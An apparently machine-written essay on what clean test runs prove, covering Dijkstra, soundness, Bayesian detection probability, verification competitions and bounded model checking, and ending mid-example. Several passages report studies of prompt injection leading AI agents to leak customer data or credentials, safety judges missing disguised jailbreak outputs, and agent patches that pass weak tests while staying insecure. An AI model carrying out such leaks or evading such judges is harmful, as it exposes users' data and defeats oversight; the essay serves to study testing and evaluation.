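# Sound but incomplete testing: what a search that finds no violation shows

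## What a search that finds no violation can tell you

Testing a system means running it on selected inputs and checking each result against a rule. Engineers test programs, chips and machine-learning models this way, usually to support a general claim, such as that a program never crashes or that a chip multiplies correctly. The claim covers every input, so one bad result refutes it. It remains unproven even after a thousand good results, because an input that nobody tried may still break the system.

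Testing of this kind is sound but incomplete. The failures it finds are real, provided somebody confirms them, but it may miss others. How much a search that finds no violation should change our beliefs therefore depends on how likely it was to find a fault if one existed. That chance can be close to one or close to zero, and the result looks the same in either case.

### A small program and some terms

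The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* works with a function that takes a list and a value and returns the element just before that value. Slightly simplified:

```
function before(s, x):
    if x is not in s: return nothing
    i = first position of x in s      (positions count from 0)
    return s[i - 1]
```

On the list [4, 7, 9], the function correctly returns 7 when given 9, 4 when given 7, and nothing when given 5. When given 4, it finds it at position 0 and then reads position −1, which does not exist.

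A *property* is a statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. Here the property is that, for every list and every value, the function reads only positions that exist. A *violation*, or counterexample, is a concrete input or run on which the property fails, such as the list [4, 7, 9] with the value 4. An *oracle* is the rule, program or person that decides whether a given run is a violation. The choice of oracle matters even for a four-line function. In many languages, reading position −1 causes an error, but Python treats −1 as the position of the last element. In Python the function would therefore return 9 without an error, and an oracle that checks only for crashes would miss the violation.

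A *falsifier* is a tool or team that searches for violations. Someone who tries the function on a hundred random lists is acting as a falsifier. A search that finds no violation is a *clean run*. A *verifier* tries to prove that the property holds on every input in a stated range, usually by reasoning about the program's text without running it. The essay's example is the verifier built into the programming language Dafny, which flags the out-of-range read. A tester finds the same fault only if they happen to ask for the first element of a list.

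### One case against all of them

The property has the form "for every input, P holds". One input on which P fails refutes it, but proving it by testing requires checking every input.

Tests can show that a program is correct if they cover every possible input, which is feasible when a function accepts only a few. A tester can also narrow the claim. If a date function passes on every day within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million days, it is correct on those days, whatever it does outside that range. Sometimes a proof shows that if a program is right on one member of a class of inputs, it is right on the whole class, so one test per class is enough. The essay lists all three cases, and the last depends mostly on the proof.

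The famous statement of the asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He presented this as a corollary to an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepts 2^54 different pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra assumes 2^14 multiplications a second and gets 30,000 years.

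Hardware is now fast enough to test that circuit on every pair of inputs. At a billion multiplications a second, one machine would take about seven months, and a thousand would take a few hours. Testing the 64-bit multipliers in ordinary computers this way is still impractical, because they accept 2^128 pairs, which would take around 10^19 years at a trillion multiplications a second.

Every product must be right, even though the machine will compute only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will compute. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" is relying on the circuit for whatever values a and b turn out to have.

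People who quote the corollary tend to drop its condition. Dijkstra argued that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. His remedy was to look inside, and to write programs whose structure makes a proof manageable. Two years later, in *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) put the point a little more gently, writing that testing is very effective at showing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

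Karl Popper held that observation can refute a universal law but cannot prove it, and that scientists should therefore try hard to refute their theories. Bertrand Meyer, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, applied this to software by calling a failed test a falsification in Popper's sense, and he defined testing as the attempt to make a program fail. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes a passage in which Popper allowed observations to support a theory only if they come from serious attempts to refute it, made where existing knowledge suggests that faults might lie. By that standard, a hundred passing runs on easy inputs would not support the claim that a program is correct.

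### Two meanings of "sound"

If a colleague reports that a sound tool examined a program and found nothing, someone who builds verifiers may conclude that the property holds. Someone who builds bug-finders would take "sound" to mean only that the tool raises no false alarms, so the result could be very weak evidence that the property holds.

Both groups are applying the same definition. An analysis is sound, in the formulation of Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, if whatever it claims is true. It is complete if it makes the claim whenever the claim is true. The two kinds of tool make opposite claims, so the words trade places:

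| Claim | Sound means | Complete means |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a violation" (bug-finder) | no false alarms | no missed violations |
| "The property holds" (verifier) | no missed violations | no false alarms |

A sound verifier reports "holds" only when the property holds, so it never reports "holds" when the property fails. If any other result is treated as an alarm, the verifier becomes a bug finder that misses no violations, though some of its alarms will be false. Smaragdakis puts it as "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

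In *Soundness and Completeness*, Bertrand Meyer shows that the same mistake can count as incompleteness or unsoundness, depending on what the analysis is for. In his example, an analyser wrongly concludes that a piece of code can never run. If the analyser's purpose is to warn programmers about dead code, this is a false alarm, which Meyer counts as incompleteness. But a compiler that uses the same conclusion to delete dead code would remove something the program needs, so the analysis is unsound.

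Even people who build these tools professionally share this confusion. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finder for C and C++, called their product unsound because it did not verify the absence of errors and skipped code that was hard to analyse. The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014) objects that missing a bug does not make any of a bug-finder's reports false. By that standard, Coverity was unsound only when it reported errors that did not exist.

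From here on, a *sound check* reports only real violations, and a *complete check* reports a violation whenever one exists. For a verifier, we will say that its proofs are sound.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can be both sound and complete for every program. This follows from a theorem in Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, which proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, a non-trivial property of what programs do when they run. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

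No tool can always determine correctly whether a program ever reads outside a list. Suppose such a tool existed. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program that first runs A on i inside a simulator, so that A's bad reads don't count as reads by the new program, and then reads position −1 of a list. The new program makes a bad read exactly when A halts on i. The tool could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

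The theorem rules out a tool that covers every program, always answers and is always right. Toolmakers can keep two of these properties and relax the third. Meyer points out that existing analysers correctly determine whether a program terminates for very large classes of programs, particularly when the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on each pass through a loop. A tool can also leave some questions unanswered. Smaragdakis describes an analysis of Java programs that lists the possible values of a variable only when it can guarantee that the list is complete. It does this for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs and gives no bound for the rest.

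Or the tool can give some wrong answers. After the function in the list example was repaired, Dafny stopped reporting the original fault but raised a new alarm about reading from an empty list, which could not happen at that point in the program. Meyer thinks false alarms are less harmful than missed errors in principle, but observes that in practice they make an analyser useless because people stop reading its output. A falsifier can miss errors instead, so a run that finds none leaves it uncertain whether any exist.

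Dijkstra's multiplier has finitely many inputs and always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it and an exhaustive test would give the right answer. The only obstacle is the time the test would take. More computing power can remove that obstacle but not the undecidability that Rice's theorem establishes, so a tester should know which of the two applies.

### Belief after a clean run

Dijkstra's sentence is about proof. A run that finds no violation can be good evidence even when it falls well short of proof, and we can use elementary probability to calculate how strong that evidence is.

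Let r be the probability, before the search, that a violation exists. Let d be the *detection probability*, the chance that the search would report a violation if the system had one of the kind sought. Assume that the check is sound, so that a system with no violation always gives a clean run. A clean run can then come about in two ways. Either a violation exists and the search misses it, with probability r(1 − d), or no violation exists, with probability 1 − r. The probability that a violation exists, given the clean run, is the first as a share of the total:

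r(1 − d) / ( r(1 − d) + 1 − r )

With even odds at the start (r = 0.5), a search that finds no violation lowers the probability that one exists to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, if the search had a 95% chance of catching it. If the search had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 0.90/1.90, or about 0.47. Other starting points give the following results.

| Before the search | After, if d = 0.10 | After, if d = 0.50 | After, if d = 0.95 |
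|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

In the bottom right cell, a very good search of a system that was probably faulty still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance of a fault. High values of r are not unusual. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability something like p^N. With a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that probability is 0.37, so r is 0.63.

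For the list function, d can vary widely between searches with the same number of trials. One tester generates lists of ten different numbers and asks each time for a randomly chosen member of the list. The faulty case, the first element, comes up one time in ten, so d for twenty trials is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. A second tester draws the value at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000,000, without regard to the list. The value matches the first element about once in a million trials, so d for twenty trials is about 0.00002. Suppose both testers report twenty trials and no violation. Starting from r = 0.5, the first report lowers the probability of a violation to 0.11, and the second leaves it at almost exactly 0.5.

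A search's chance of exposing a fault depends on what fraction of the possible cases the fault affects and whether the search tries those cases. Meyer overlooks this when he makes the common argument that testing reveals little about a program's quality because even ten million runs cover a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The first tester's twenty lists covered a far smaller fraction, and they had an 88% chance of exposing the fault. If a defect in the 27-bit multiplier spoils one product in a thousand, 5,000 random products will expose it with probability 0.993. If it spoils exactly one pair out of 2^54, the same 5,000 products have less than one chance in a trillion of exposing it. Dijkstra was right to worry about faults of this second sort, the "critical" cases that sampling misses.

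So each value of d applies to one kind of violation. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a system has a fault of a kind the search catches 95% of the time, a 25% chance that it has a fault of a kind the search cannot catch, and a 50% chance that it has neither. After a clean run, the probability of some fault is 0.34, almost all of it (0.33) from the kind the search cannot catch. Repeating the search will not reveal a fault of that kind. The calculation depends on d, which testers rarely know and have to measure, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds.

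### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) gave a warning similar to Dijkstra's in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. Their example is a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with injection treatment for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. At that size, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance even if the difference they cared about was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

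That trial is less informative than the formula above suggests, because a significance test is not a sound check. At the conventional threshold, it reports a difference about 5% of the time when none exists. If f is the rate of such false reports, the 1 − r in the denominator becomes (1 − r)(1 − f). With d and f both at 5%, the factors 1 − d and 1 − f cancel and the probability stays at r, so the "negative" result carried essentially no information about the difference in question.

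Misreading such results can have serious consequences. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a statistically significant effect, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland attribute a long delay in recognising the treatment's value to the non-significant results of individual trials.

As a general principle, though, the slogan is false. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* summarises the Bayesian argument that the philosopher Elliott Sober gave in 2009. Failing to find evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis when the evidence was likely to turn up if the hypothesis were true, and only slightly when it was not. For a sound check with any d above zero, finding no violation therefore lowers the probability that there is one. When d is small, the effect is so slight that people say there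 is none, which is mostly harmless.

The slogan's history supports Sober's point. Brewer traces it to an 1895 article by a geologist who credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land to the supposed height, it should have left traces "in innumerable localities", and geologists had found very few. Because so many places should have held traces, Bell had good reason to think that d was high.

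Brewer does not think an inference from missing evidence should be judged by probability alone. Some geologists infer that the present era of plate tectonics began only about a billion years ago, because certain rocks that form when one plate slides under another are missing from most of the older record. Rocks that old may have been destroyed, so nobody could confidently expect to find them. Brewer still defends the inference because it leads researchers to examine its assumptions, such as how fast erosion removes each type of rock. That seems to justify investigating the conclusion but gives little reason to believe it. The geologist in Brewer's main example also spends much of his effort arguing that the rocks would have survived, which amounts to arguing that d is high.

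### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this requirement. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she says that a claim has passed no real test if little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives a more exact version with two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, the test must have had a very high probability of producing a result that agreed with it less well. A clean run always meets the first condition. For a search with a sound oracle, the probability in the second condition is d.

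This standard is demanding when applied strictly. "No product comes out wrong" is false if even one of the multiplier's 2^54 input pairs gives a wrong answer, and random sampling is very unlikely to find that pair. So 5,000 correct random products barely test this claim, though they are a severe test of the weaker claim that fewer than one product in a thousand comes out wrong. A tester who wants a well-supported claim will usually have to make one that is narrower than the original property.

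For any fixed rate of failure, d approaches 1 as the number of independent random trials grows. But after any finite number of trials, some failure rates are still low enough that the tester will probably miss them. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, a recent critique of Mayo's account, finds a related difficulty in statistical testing generally. Accepting hypotheses whenever severity passes a fixed threshold does not reliably converge as data accumulate. The threshold has to rise with the sample size, and unless it rises at a suitable rate, convergence is guaranteed only for each possible truth separately.

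Mayo also insists that a well-tested claim is different from a probable one, and the formula shows the difference. With r = 0.9 and d = 0.95, the system has passed a severe test and still has a 31% chance of containing a violation. With r = 0.001 and d = 0.10, the chance is under 0.1%, but the search barely lowered it. This is a reason to state d separately when reporting a clean run. People who disagree about r, as a developer and a regulator often will, can still agree on d and calculate the chance of a violation from their own r.

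## Stating the property and confirming a violation

The formula for belief after a clean run assumed that the property is definitely true or false and that the check never raises a false alarm. The tester has to ensure both. That starts with deciding what "works" means, because people use similar words for claims that need very different evidence.

### Three claims about failure

A *universal claim* is that a system never fails. A *rate claim* is that it fails at most once in N uses. An *adversarial claim* is that it does not fail even when someone searches for a failure.

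*A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines correctness as consistency with a specification "always and in all circumstances", and adds that developers almost never achieve it for non-trivial specifications. It defines reliability as the likelihood of correct behaviour in expected use.

One violation refutes a universal claim, however contrived the input, but not a claim about a rate. If the 27-bit multiplier gives the wrong product for only one pair of inputs, "at most one product in a billion is wrong" is still true for random inputs.

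A tester can refute a claimed failure rate only by randomly sampling the use in question and finding more failures than that rate can plausibly explain. Suppose the claim is one failure in 1,000 uses. If the true rate is exactly that, a sample of 1,000 uses has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, so a single failure is unsurprising. The chance of five or more is only about 0.4%, so finding that many would be strong evidence against the claim. Failures found by deliberately searching for them don't belong in this count, because such a search does not sample ordinary use.

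A claim about how often a fault appears also has to specify the kind of use, because the same fault can appear often in one kind of use and almost never in another, as it did for the two testers of the list function.

Usage rates matter little for an adversarial claim, because the searcher chooses the inputs. Someone who reads the list function's code can ask for the first element on the first try. The claim has to specify limits on the searcher's access, knowledge and number of attempts. Without those limits, it amounts to a claim about every input the searcher could submit.

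*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for a benchmark of automated tools that attack AI agents. Each of its 46 scenarios fixes a starting state, a security policy, the breach the attacker wants and the actions the attacker may take. In one, the attacker is a seller in an online shop who can post a product review but cannot read customers' orders. The attack succeeds if a shopper's AI assistant emails customer data to the seller. An attacker who plants content gets one injection per attempt, and one who messages the agent directly gets up to ten turns.

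A rate claim and a limited adversarial claim can each be true while the other is false. A failure rate of one in a billion does not protect against someone who can pick an input that causes a failure. A system that withstands a hundred expert attacks may still fail once in 10,000 ordinary uses, which at ten million uses a day means 1,000 failures a day.

| Claim | What refutes it | What supports it |
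|---|---|---|
| Never fails | One confirmed violation | A proof, or a test of every input |
| Fails at most once in N uses | More failures in a random sample of that use than the rate can explain | A large enough random sample of that use |
| Does not fail under search | One confirmed violation found within the stated limits | Searches with a high detection probability, or a proof |

Sometimes the property that matters is hard to test, and checking a stricter one works better. Pezzè and Young describe a web service whose users change shared data. Two processes that write at the same moment can corrupt the data, though perhaps very rarely. If the programmers adopt a locking protocol that is known to prevent corruption, a tester can look for breaches of the protocol instead. These can show up even in runs that don't corrupt the data, which raises the probability of detection. However, some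 programs break the protocol and never corrupt anything, so a breach confirms only that the program violates the protocol.

### Replaying a reported violation

A check is sound only if somebody confirms what it reports. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no small change to a particular image changes the label the network gives it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Guessing an answer that the organisers are sure to check therefore gains points on average only if the guess is more than 94% likely to be right.

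The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. If the new output breaks the property, every tool that answered "holds" was wrong. The organisers therefore penalise a false "holds" only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

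In 2025 the organisers found inputs that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine and not on another. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot represent 2^24 + 1. Computing a network's output takes many additions, and different hardware may do them in different orders. When an output lies almost exactly on the boundary, rounding determines whether it counts as a violation.

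The organisers scored everything twice, once with zero tolerance and once accepting outputs within 0.000001 of a violation. The looser rule can accept more counterexamples, and each one can make other tools' "holds" answers count as incorrect. Incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495, though 437 of the 495 came from one tool that relied on sampling. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the only change in the ranking was a swap between fifth and sixth place.

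A deeper problem with a tolerance is that it changes the property being checked, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A property that holds exactly may fail when loosened slightly, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both be correct. Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. An output within 0.0001 of violating the property earns full points, but only an output that violates it exactly can refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline input still depends on the implementation.

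The property should name the system people will use, including its software and hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when arithmetic is done in a particular order or at a particular precision. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested, because the verifiers' proofs were about an ideal network with exact arithmetic. Similarly, a tester who finds a violation on a developer's copy needs to replay it on the deployed system before counting it against that system.

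Some systems give different results even on the same machine. Zhou and colleagues restore each application to a saved state before every attempt and run each attack three times. In a scenario where the attacker tries to make a coding agent disclose credentials, all four attack tools succeeded at least once, but none succeeded all three times. A success still counts after a failed replay if there is good evidence that the breach occurred. GreyZone's oracles look for that evidence in application records, because an agent may say it has leaked data when it hasn't. In the shop scenario, the oracle searches outgoing email for real customer data.

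Replaying is less useful when the doubt is about the verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used an automated judge to flag harmful responses from four language models under attack. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 of the flagged responses and found many of them harmless. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses, and the attack will seem to have worked. Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. These were hard cases, since one judge had already flagged all of them, and the sample provides little evidence about harmful responses that judge missed.

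### Oracles that miss violations

A search can trigger a fault without anyone noticing. If it triggers the fault with probability 0.95 and the oracle then flags it with probability 0.4, the detection probability is 0.38. More trials won't help if the oracle always misses that kind of fault.

Memory errors are the standard example in conventional software. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs, and its usual oracle is whether the program crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes how this oracle can miss a memory error. A program writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites a pointer, which is a stored memory address. The program will usually crash when it uses the pointer if the new value is not a valid address, but if the value is valid, the program may finish with a wrong result and the fuzzer will not record the error.

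Testers can add a sanitizer, which checks memory accesses and stops the program when it finds a bad one. *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* (2022) notes that sanitizers slow fuzzing considerably, so the tester gets fewer trials. A sanitizer can still improve the chance of finding a fault. If the fault is rare, halving the number of trials while making the oracle four times as likely to recognise it roughly doubles the detection probability.

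Language-model judges also miss violations, and how many they miss depends heavily on the material. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 responses and found 26 unsafe ones that it had passed. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 divided by all 270 responses rather than by the unsafe ones alone. The judge's reported precision of 94.4% implies that it caught about 169 unsafe responses, so it missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

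Other judges did much worse on disguised material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven judges on Chinese-language responses, some of them to requests rewritten as acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. The acrostics often produced unsafe responses, and all seven judges missed most of those responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A miss rate measured on one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on another, so a tester who wants to correct a failure estimate for the judge's errors needs labels from the material under test.

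Ordinary software tests can also be too weak to check the property people have in mind. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks on which AI agents write patches, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half the tasks and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

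One of the tasks was to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The function that passes it accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, and those patches failed. Their summary of the request does not mention such passwords, so someone could fairly object that the new test adds a requirement. This is a reason to settle the property before judging the patches.

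### Patches that passed their tests and were still insecure

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws that functional tests miss. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model plan and edit code. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in 65 it had to repair a known vulnerability in real software. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

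This made 1,050 runs. Bai and colleagues excluded 20 that timed out, crashed or produced incomplete output, leaving 1,030. They first checked that each patch was valid Python and passed the available functional tests. They then ran two automated security checks, a standard code scanner and a score for risky patterns such as user input reaching a dangerous command. The security checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional tests. The researchers reviewed these manually and confirmed 170 as insecure, including 39 in which the agent had attempted a defence but left it incomplete. The other 82, nearly a third of those flagged, were false alarms.

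In one confirmed case, the agent had to fix code that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert commands. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. In 82 of the 170 failures, the patch lacked a necessary defence, in 36 it had a weak one, and in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability. Several frameworks include a second agent that reviews the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the problem.

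The study by Bai and colleagues shows that functional tests can pass many patches with serious security flaws. It does not support dividing 170 by 1,030 to conclude that 16.5% of agents' patches have hidden security flaws. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to fill out their categories of failure, and they did not manually review patches that both security checks had passed. The 170 cases are also not independent, since 107 of them come from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. Reviewers confirmed the cases by reading the code, which is weaker evidence than a replayed attack. A second reviewer coded 35 cases and agreed with the first in 30 on whether the failure was real.

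### Timeouts and failed deliveries

A trial that never produced a result is missing data, so the 20 runs that Bai and colleagues excluded count as neither secure nor insecure patches. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that if the malicious message never reached the agent, or the run timed out, the trial doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted the attack. VNN-COMP likewise gives a timeout zero points, the same as "unknown". A timeout is a violation only when the property includes a deadline.

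Counting missing trials as clean makes a system look better than the evidence allows. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts, 50 time out, and the other 950 show no violation. It would be wrong to report no violations in 1,000 trials, because only 950 finished. Those 950 are a fair guide to all 1,000 only if the timeouts had nothing to do with the fault, and they may well have been related. For example, a deeply nested file that makes a program hang may also be the kind of file that would make it corrupt memory. Without knowing why the 50 runs timed out, the tester can say only that between 0% and 5% of the attempts would have ended in a violation.

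The same calculation can show that missing trials hardly matter. In GreyZone's main evaluation, 134 of 552 valid runs (24.3%) ended in a confirmed breach. Zhou and colleagues excluded ten other attempts, eight invalid and two incomplete. The rate would be 25.6% if all ten were counted as breaches and 23.8% if none were.

Rerunning a failed trial is reasonable when something outside the system caused the failure, such as a dropped network connection. But if the input caused a timeout, replacing it with an easier one removes a hard case from the test. A tester should therefore record the number of attempts, the number of valid trials, and the reason each invalid trial failed.

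## Checking whether the search can be made complete

Before spending a budget on a partial search, a tester should find out whether a complete or nearly complete one is possible.

### Trying every input

A function that accepts one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all takes about 72 minutes. Trying all 2^64 values of a 64-bit number at the same speed would take about 585,000 years. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

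*From Tests to Properties*, a chapter of a Brown University course text, recommends exhaustive testing for small input spaces such as the 32-bit floating-point numbers. According to a comment in the source file *float test.cc*, testing all of them took 12 minutes on a single thread, or about six million tests a second. But even adding two such numbers involves 64 bits of input, and testing every pair at that speed would take about 98,000 years.

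Sometimes a little reasoning reduces an infinite set of inputs to a set small enough to test in full. The Brown chapter tests Python's median function on random lists of integers, checking that at least half the elements are no larger than the median and at least half are no smaller. The test found a violation for a list containing 9,502,318,016,360,823 twice, where Python returned a number ending in 824. Python returns the median of an even-length list as a floating-point number, and that format cannot represent every integer above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15.

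The chapter then limits the integers to the range from −1,000 to 1,000 and tries 50,000 random lists. It finds no violation, but notes that one might still exist. The code of the median function makes a complete check possible. The function sorts the list and returns the middle element or, if the length is even, the average of the two middle elements, so it is enough to check that the computed average of two integers never falls outside them. A computer can try all of the roughly four million pairs in the range in seconds. If the sorting is correct, this check covers lists of every length.

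In *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, the computer scientist John Regehr objects that even an exhaustive test covers only the platform it ran on. His example is a C function that should return its argument for the 11 integers from −5 to 5, but contains no instruction to return anything. It gave the right answer for all 11 when compiled without optimisation, but with optimisation it returned 1,322,972,520 for −5 and 17 for 5. C does not define what the caller of such a function receives, so the unoptimised version worked by accident.

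Regehr concludes that an exhaustive test establishes a fact about a physical machine, whereas a proof is about a mathematical description. He suggests that the test could become a proof if each result were calculated from a formal definition of the language or processor. A reader replied that the test was already a proof, but about the compiled program rather than the C code. Either way, the tester should record the compiler, its settings and the hardware, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

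Regehr also points out that a full test would have to cover every possible state of the hardware and operating system. Many programs also keep their own state. A function that counts its calls and fails on the ten-billionth could pass a test of all 2^32 inputs. For a program like that, the tester has to cover sequences of inputs.

### Runs of limited length

Bounded model checking covers every run of up to k steps, where the tester chooses k. The tool builds a logical formula that can be made true exactly when one of these runs violates the property. The formula has variables for the program's state at each step. It requires the first state to be a permitted starting state, each later state to follow from the one before, and at least one state to break the property. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a violation that the tester can replay.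 If it proves that there are none, no input causes a violation within k steps.

The solver checks all the inputs together, so it may cover 2^64 of them in seconds, but on a hard formula it may run for days without returning an answer.

The following program sets the first n elements of a list to zero. The list has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and the property to check is that the program writes only to these positions.

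```
read n                  (a number from 0 to 10)
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

With a bound of five passes through the loop, the tool finds no violation, because the fifth pass writes to position 4. The tool then checks whether i < n can still be true after five passes, which would allow a longer run. It can, for any n from 6 to 10, so the result does not yet cover the whole program. With a bound of nine, the tool finds that the program writes to position 8 when n = 9.

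Suppose the programmer fixes this by rejecting any n above 8. With a bound of eight, the tool finds no violation, and it also finds that i < n is always false after eight passes. No run can make more than eight passes, so the search has covered every run and proves that no violation exists.

Servers and flight controllers are meant to run indefinitely, so some runs are always longer than the search's bound. A search that finds no violation can still prove that the property holds if its bound reaches the *completeness threshold*. This is a number of steps large enough that, if the system can violate the property at all, some run of at most that length violates it.

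For a property of single states, such as "the two traffic lights are never both green", a search is complete if it covers every run of up to N − 1 steps, where N is the number of possible states. If a run visits the same state twice, cutting out the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter run that ends in the same state. Every reachable state can therefore be reached by a run that never repeats a state, and such a run has at most N − 1 steps.

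Suppose a controller's only memory is a three-bit counter, which goes up by one at each step if someone is pressing a button and otherwise returns to zero. The controller has eight states, so a bound of 7 is enough. If it fails when the counter reaches 7, a search with any bound up to 6 finds no fault, and a search with a bound of 7 finds it. With a 32-bit counter, a fault at the highest value would be more than four billion steps away.

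The smallest sufficient bound is often far below N − 1, but finding it can be as hard as the original problem. A bound of N − 1 is rarely practical, since a program with only 100 bits of memory has 2^100 states.

Verifiers can often avoid long runs by using an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. In the repaired program, "i is never negative" is an invariant. Inside the loop i is also less than n, and n is at most 8, so every write goes to a position from 0 to 7. The same argument would work for a list with a million positions, where bounded model checking would need a bound of a million passes.

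Verifiers now attempt such proofs on real code. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe a competition with 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 tasks, some taken from Linux device drivers. The properties include valid memory access, no integer overflow and termination. Each verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task. It gains 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a wrong one. It gains 1 point for finding a real violation and loses 16 for a false alarm, so in both cases one wrong answer cancels 16 right ones.

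For some kinds of task, a verifier that reports a proof must also supply a witness, which can include the invariants used in the proof. The proof earns points only if a separate tool confirms the witness. The competition does not yet support such witnesses for memory safety, so the organisers can only compare the verifier's answer with the expected one.

### When violations must be common

A random search can come very close to complete if someone has proved that violations are common whenever they exist. The Miller–Rabin test, used to find large primes for encryption keys, is the standard example.

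To test an odd number n, the program picks a random *base* a between 1 and n − 1. It writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd, and computes the remainders when a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(2^(s−1) × d) are divided by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. A base for which neither is true is called a witness, and it proves that n is composite, meaning that n has factors other than 1 and itself.

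For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 220 is 4 × 55, so the test computes the remainders of a^55 and a^110 modulo 221. Base 2 gives 128 and 30, which proves that 221 is composite. Base 47 gives 174 and 220, so 221 passes. Only six of the 220 possible bases let it pass.

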